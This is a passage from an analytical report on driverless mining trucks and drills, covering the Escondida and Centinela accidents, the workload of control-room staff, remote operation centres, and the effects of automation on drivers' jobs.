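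Together these precautions could take 315 hours, almost half of the 700 extra hours that Rio Tinto reported for each driverless truck in 2017. A crewed mine would lose some of this time too, because its trucks also slide and its roads need grading. The driverless fleet loses more time than a crewed one only when it has to slow down or stop in conditions that drivers could manage.

Stopping the trucks is the most expensive measure in the table and the hardest to decide on. A mine needs to stop before a truck slides, but stopping for every shower would lose much of the benefit of running day and night. Managers could set the threshold in advance, for instance by having a crewed light vehicle do a braking test on the steepest ramp at the start of each shift and after rain or snow. Staff would have to calibrate the test because a light vehicle's tyres grip differently from a haul truck's. They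 would also need the authority to halt the fleet based on the result without asking someone responsible for the day's tonnage.

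## Escondida and the control rooms: the work that remains

In July 2025 BHP said it had finished a five-year rollout of 33 driverless trucks and eight driverless drills at Escondida Norte, one of the two main pits at the world's largest copper mine, in northern Chile. In late August the mine's union reported two accidents involving the trucks and warned that workers were in danger. BHP replied that it no longer exposed anyone to moving material in the pit. The dispute was mainly about the people who still work around the trucks.

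### Two accounts of the accidents

According to the union, a driverless truck collided with a shovel (a large excavator) on 25 August, and another truck had overturned the week before. The union reported no injuries. BHP said that one of the accidents had happened in March. It must have meant the overturned truck, because it said separately that the shovel collision was still under internal investigation. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* reports both accounts but does not establish when the truck overturned.

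The date matters because the union argued that the danger had become clear less than a month after BHP's announcement. If the truck overturned in March, the mine was still introducing the system, and only the shovel collision came after the announcement.

BHP said the shovel collision had exposed nobody to danger, and that the company had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. Patricio Tapia, the head of the union, replied that workers no longer operate the trucks but still do other jobs in the area, such as maintaining the roads. BHP's claim to have eliminated exposure is hard to accept unless it has also automated the graders and water carts, or keeps them away whenever trucks are running. Its claim about the collision may be true, but a shovel normally has an operator in its cab, and BHP did not say where the operator was.

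Two accidents without a reported injury are also too little evidence for the union's claim of "a huge risk". Both sides had an interest in the dispute. The union has gone on strike during contract negotiations, and BHP had just been promoting the pit as a success.

BHP does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation, but it has since released production figures. EV Magazine's *The Autonomous Electric Vehicles Inside BHP's Mines* reports that Escondida Norte has 33 driverless trucks and 11 drills, and that the autonomous zone supplies about 30% of the mine's production. It gives a total of more than 350,000 tonnes of material a day. If that total is for the zone alone, each truck moves about 3.9 million tonnes a year, slightly more than Rio Tinto's driverless trucks did before 2018. The accidents therefore don't seem to have held back production for long.

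An apparently more serious accident followed at Centinela, another copper mine in the same region. In November 2026 a driverless truck there went over an edge after losing communication, according to *Camión autónomo se desbarranca en Minera Centinela tras perder comunicación durante operación* (Bejarano, 2026). The company closed off the area and began an investigation. A driverless truck should stop when it loses its radio link, so investigators will need to establish whether this one failed to brake, braked too late or slid.

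### What a driverless drill does

Drills, which bore the holes for explosives, are the other main driverless machine at surface mines. A driverless rig drives to the next hole on a digital plan, levels itself on its jacks, and drills to the planned depth. It then pulls out the drill string, raises the jacks and moves on. Staff draw up the pattern of holes and set the boundary within which the rig may work. A person can take over by remote control if, for example, the drill bit gets stuck.

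A drill rig moves slowly and spends most of its time in one place, so one person can look after several. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues show a workstation from which one person controls three rigs. At that ratio, Escondida Norte's 11 drills would need four workstations. At 4.2 people per post, staffing them day and night would take about 17 people, compared with 46 if every drill had an operator on board.

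One mine reported that its driverless rigs drilled 37% faster, with better accuracy and availability. That is more than the 12% to 15% that the Pilbara companies reported for trucks, but the 37% figure comes from the mine's own presentation. It is unclear whether that figure measures metres drilled per hour of drilling or per shift, which would include the time saved on breaks. Faster drilling increases a mine's output only if the excavators were waiting for blasted rock. Accuracy may be worth more, since badly placed holes leave boulders that are hard to dig and load.

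The benefit to the operator is clearer. A crewed drill often works near the edge of a bench or under a high wall of rock, in dust, noise and vibration, and its operator has to climb on and off. Automating the drill removes the operator from these hazards.

The Western Australian incident summaries include six cases involving driverless drills. Two rigs ran into a windrow or a trough, three collided or nearly collided with another rig, and one hit a parked light vehicle. The summaries give no reason why obstacle avoidance failed in the collisions between vehicles.

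One of the near collisions was the May 2018 case in which a rig followed a wrongly entered boundary into a crewed area. Its low speed probably gave workers time to have it stopped, about 15 metres from a crewed rig. At an assumed 2 km/h, a rig takes 27 seconds to cover 15 metres. After the same error on a haul road, a truck at 40 km/h would cover that distance in less than a second and a half, leaving no time for a radio call.

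Remote control can also confuse the operator. At one workstation, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found a wireless Xbox controller whose buttons did different things depending on whether the rig was drilling, setting up or driving. An operator who mistook the mode could trigger the wrong movement. The control for raising the mast also worked the opposite way from those for raising the jacks and the drill string. The researchers suggest using sound to indicate the current mode, so the operator doesn't have to check a screen.

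### The tasks that drivers used to do

*From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2023) reports interviews with 25 employees of a Western Australian mine that had switched to driverless trucks. Their employer had created new jobs and redefined old ones. Employees now built the virtual model of the mine, cleared objects that the trucks had detected, and called trucks in to be loaded. They drove far less and learned more computer skills.

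Some of these tasks exist only because the trucks lack a driver's judgement. When a truck stops for a tumbleweed, for example, somebody has to identify the object and clear the truck to continue. Pascoe and colleagues also found that workers had to adapt to situations the system's designers had not planned for. Such work is easy to leave out of a business case because nobody knows how much there will be until the trucks are running.

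Many of these small decisions now reach the same person. One controller, who looked after about 25 trucks, told Pascoe that a crewed mine had 40 drivers who could think for themselves. He or she called the new work "relentless". If each truck makes two trips an hour, 25 trucks start a new trip every 72 seconds. The software handles nearly all the trips, but if one in 20 needed a person, the controller would have a new problem every 24 minutes, on top of radio calls and requests for access.

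The problems also tend to come in clusters. Heavy rain can make trucks slide, interrupt the radio network and bring a burst of calls from the pit, all within a few minutes. A controller who copes well with the average workload may still be overwhelmed when quick decisions matter most.

### Seven control rooms

*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) gives the most detailed account of controllers' working conditions. Over six years, Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four Australian coal and iron ore companies and informally interviewed more than 100 people in the industry. Some rooms ran crewed fleets and others ran driverless ones. Chirgwin had helped set up a manufacturer's first driverless fleet in Australia, and returned to that operation six years later to work as a controller for five months.

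Controllers often went up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some went a whole 12-hour shift. Many ate at their desks, and several fell asleep there, although the company provided sleep pods. Often nobody was free to relieve them, so a colleague or supervisor had to cover breaks on top of their own work, and controllers tended to cut their breaks short.

Chirgwin combined the lists of duties from all seven rooms into a list of 232 tasks. The controller was responsible for 52 of them, three times as many as anyone else. These counts don't isolate the effect of automation, because they include rooms with crewed fleets, whose controllers also described their workload as high. But several people who had worked with both crewed and driverless fleets had expected automation to make their work easier and found that it made it harder. The tasks were largely the same, but they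 came more often. Controllers who ran crewed and driverless trucks together had the most to keep track of.

Of 50 controllers interviewed, 38 mentioned health problems, including migraines, poor sleep, weight gain, urinary tract infections and diabetes. Missed breaks could plausibly contribute to some of these, but Chirgwin did not establish a link with the job and had no comparison group. Truck drivers also sit through 12-hour shifts, day and night, and might have reported similar problems if asked the same questions.

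The study has other limits. Chirgwin knew the job well enough to notice things outsiders might miss, but that familiarity may also have influenced what Chirgwin chose to report. The observations ended by 2021, and companies may have hired more controllers since then. Most of those interviewed said they liked their job.

Some of the controllers' excess workload would be easy to remove. Every controller interviewed had to write reports on the shift's events, although the software already recorded much of this information. Other duties, such as monitoring creek levels, had little to do with running trucks.

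A shortage of controllers is harder to fix because it sustains itself. Companies could not spare controllers for training, and experienced controllers of crewed fleets often waited two or three months for their first course on the new system. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe the same cycle, in which a shortage leads to overwork, burnout and resignations, which worsen the shortage.

Giving controllers proper breaks takes more than one person per desk. If each controller is to have 90 minutes of breaks in a 12-hour shift, one relief controller can cover at most eight desks. A mine with a single desk would need a second trained person on every shift, who would have no relief work for most of it. A central control room can share relief staff among several mines if those staff know each pit. This may be why Chirgwin found that breaks were better at one of the city-based centres.

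### When the control room moves to the city

Mines usually put their first control rooms for driverless trucks on site, but companies increasingly move controllers to remote centres such as Rio Tinto's in Perth. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues warn that distance makes it harder for controllers to know the condition of the roads.

A controller who works beside the pit learns about road conditions informally, for example by driving from the camp in the rain or hearing from a grader operator at shift change that one corner is breaking up. A controller in a city depends on instruments and on what people report. Someone who radios in about a wet ramp also can't see whether the controller is already busy with other calls, telephones and alarms. People who have never met may find it harder to judge how urgent a message is, particularly if the controller has little field experience.

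Suppose 25 trucks each descend a slippery ramp twice an hour. If a grader operator waits five minutes for the controller to answer, about four more trucks will go down it. A mine could avoid this wait by letting trained people in the pit lower the speed limit themselves and tell the controller afterwards. They would sometimes slow the trucks unnecessarily, but that costs less than a collision.

Instruments can replace some of the lost knowledge. Rain gauges, cameras and wheel-slip alarms work as well from a distance as on site, although the alarms only sound after a truck has begun to slip. The move to the city also seemed to take some decisions away from controllers at the operation where Chirgwin worked twice. If controllers have to ask permission before slowing the fleet, that adds another delay.

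Moving off site let controllers live at home instead of in a camp, but many now travelled more than 30 minutes each way, compared with a few minutes on site. Few could use public transport because of their shift times, so most drove home tired after 12 hours at a desk. Chirgwin concluded that the move had brought controllers little benefit. A former driver who already flew to the mine from Perth would probably see it differently from one who had to leave a mining town to keep working.

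### How many jobs go

Australia had about 1,000 driverless trucks in July 2025. At 4.2 drivers per crewed truck, they do work that would otherwise employ about 4,300 drivers. If supporting them takes 0.8 people per truck, as Caterpillar's manager said in 2018, that adds about 800 jobs, for a net reduction of 3,500. Companies bought some of the trucks for new mines, so many of those 4,300 driving jobs never existed. Nobody was dismissed from these jobs, though people who might have applied for them lost the chance.

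The Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance, an Australian training body, expects the number of truck drivers, welders and flame cutters to fall by more than 10% by 2028, according to Evans. The forecast doesn't separate the three occupations, so it can't show how many haul truck drivers will lose their jobs to automation.

At a single mine, the outcome depends heavily on how quickly the company converts its trucks. In the worked example for the Pilbara, 36 controllers and support staff replaced 210 drivers. Suppose that 15% of the drivers leave voluntarily each year (an invented rate), that the mine doesn't replace them, and that remaining drivers fill all 36 new posts.

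| | Converted in three years | Converted in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers at the start | 210 | 210 |
| Leave for their own reasons | 81 | 131 |
| Move into the new posts | 36 | 36 |
| Still need another job | 93 | 43 |

In both cases the mine ends up with 174 fewer jobs. A company could still keep a promise of no forced redundancies by finding other work for the last group, for example on excavators and graders or at another mine. Such a promise protects existing employees, but not the number of jobs. It is easiest to keep where many workers leave every year, and a slow conversion like Roy Hill's gives them more time to leave.

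### What happened to the drivers

Bagdad is the best evidence that a mine can keep its drivers. Its 40 haul trucks, including the seven still crewed, would have needed about 170 drivers at 4.2 per truck. Freeport-McMoRan still employed more than 200 after the conversion, so it seems to have kept most or all of them, at least in the first months. It will take several years to see whether the company replaces drivers who leave.

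At Boddington, a gold mine in Western Australia, many former truck drivers and drill operators now supervise driverless machines from a control room. According to Evans, the mine's owner, Newmont, has acknowledged that other employees chose to leave rather than retrain. Their departures were voluntary, but an experienced driver who didn't want to watch screens for 12 hours may have had little real choice. Evans gives no numbers for either group.

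A promise that nobody will lose their job to automation is also weak because it would not cover redundancies that a company attributes to something else, and outsiders can rarely check the company's explanation. Hancock, for example, attributed Roy Hill's planned job cuts in 2026 to its new mine plan.

BHP's training figures for Escondida do not show how many drivers found new jobs. By August 2025 the company had trained more than 4,800 workers there in automation, and the total later passed 5,000. Staffing the mine's 33 driverless trucks would have taken only about 140 drivers, so nearly all the trainees must have been people learning to work near the trucks or use other new technology.

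### Who gets the new work

Some of the new posts go to newcomers. As part of a programme it launched in 2020, BHP spent about A$300 million on two Australian training centres that pay people with no mining experience while they earn a qualification. According to Evans, the company wanted to widen its pool of recruits as much as to retrain its own staff. Newcomers may be well suited to control-room work, but the posts they fill are no longer open to former drivers.

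At Escondida, women hold 64% of the jobs related to automation, according to EV Magazine. Control-room jobs can be easier to take than driving jobs for people who can't live in a camp for weeks or do physically demanding work. But BHP's percentage doesn't show how many such jobs there are. If the 33 trucks needed 0.8 support staff each, there would be about 26 jobs, about 17 of them held by women. The real number is probably higher, because the category may include drills, training and maintenance. None of these figures show what the new jobs pay or how many went to former drivers.

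A control room job does not guarantee a career either. Many controllers told Chirgwin that they saw no next step and were studying in their own time to move elsewhere. Sharon Parker, who researches technology and work at the Future of Work Institute, told Evans that people who mostly watch automated systems can become complacent and lose their manual skills. She compared them with pilots, who now have to fly by hand regularly. Mines have a similar reason to keep some people practised at driving, since someone has to recover a stranded truck, and a mine that goes back to crewed trucks, as Maules Creek did, needs many more drivers.

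The unions quoted after the accidents at Escondida and Goonyella argued about safety rather than job numbers. Safety may be their stronger argument, because companies can answer concerns about jobs by pointing to retraining, but they still need people on the roads near the trucks. Jobs and safety are also connected through bargaining power. A drivers' strike used to stop every truck in a pit. At Escondida Norte, the trucks could in principle keep running during a strike, but only if someone was still operating the shovels, and only until a road needed grading.
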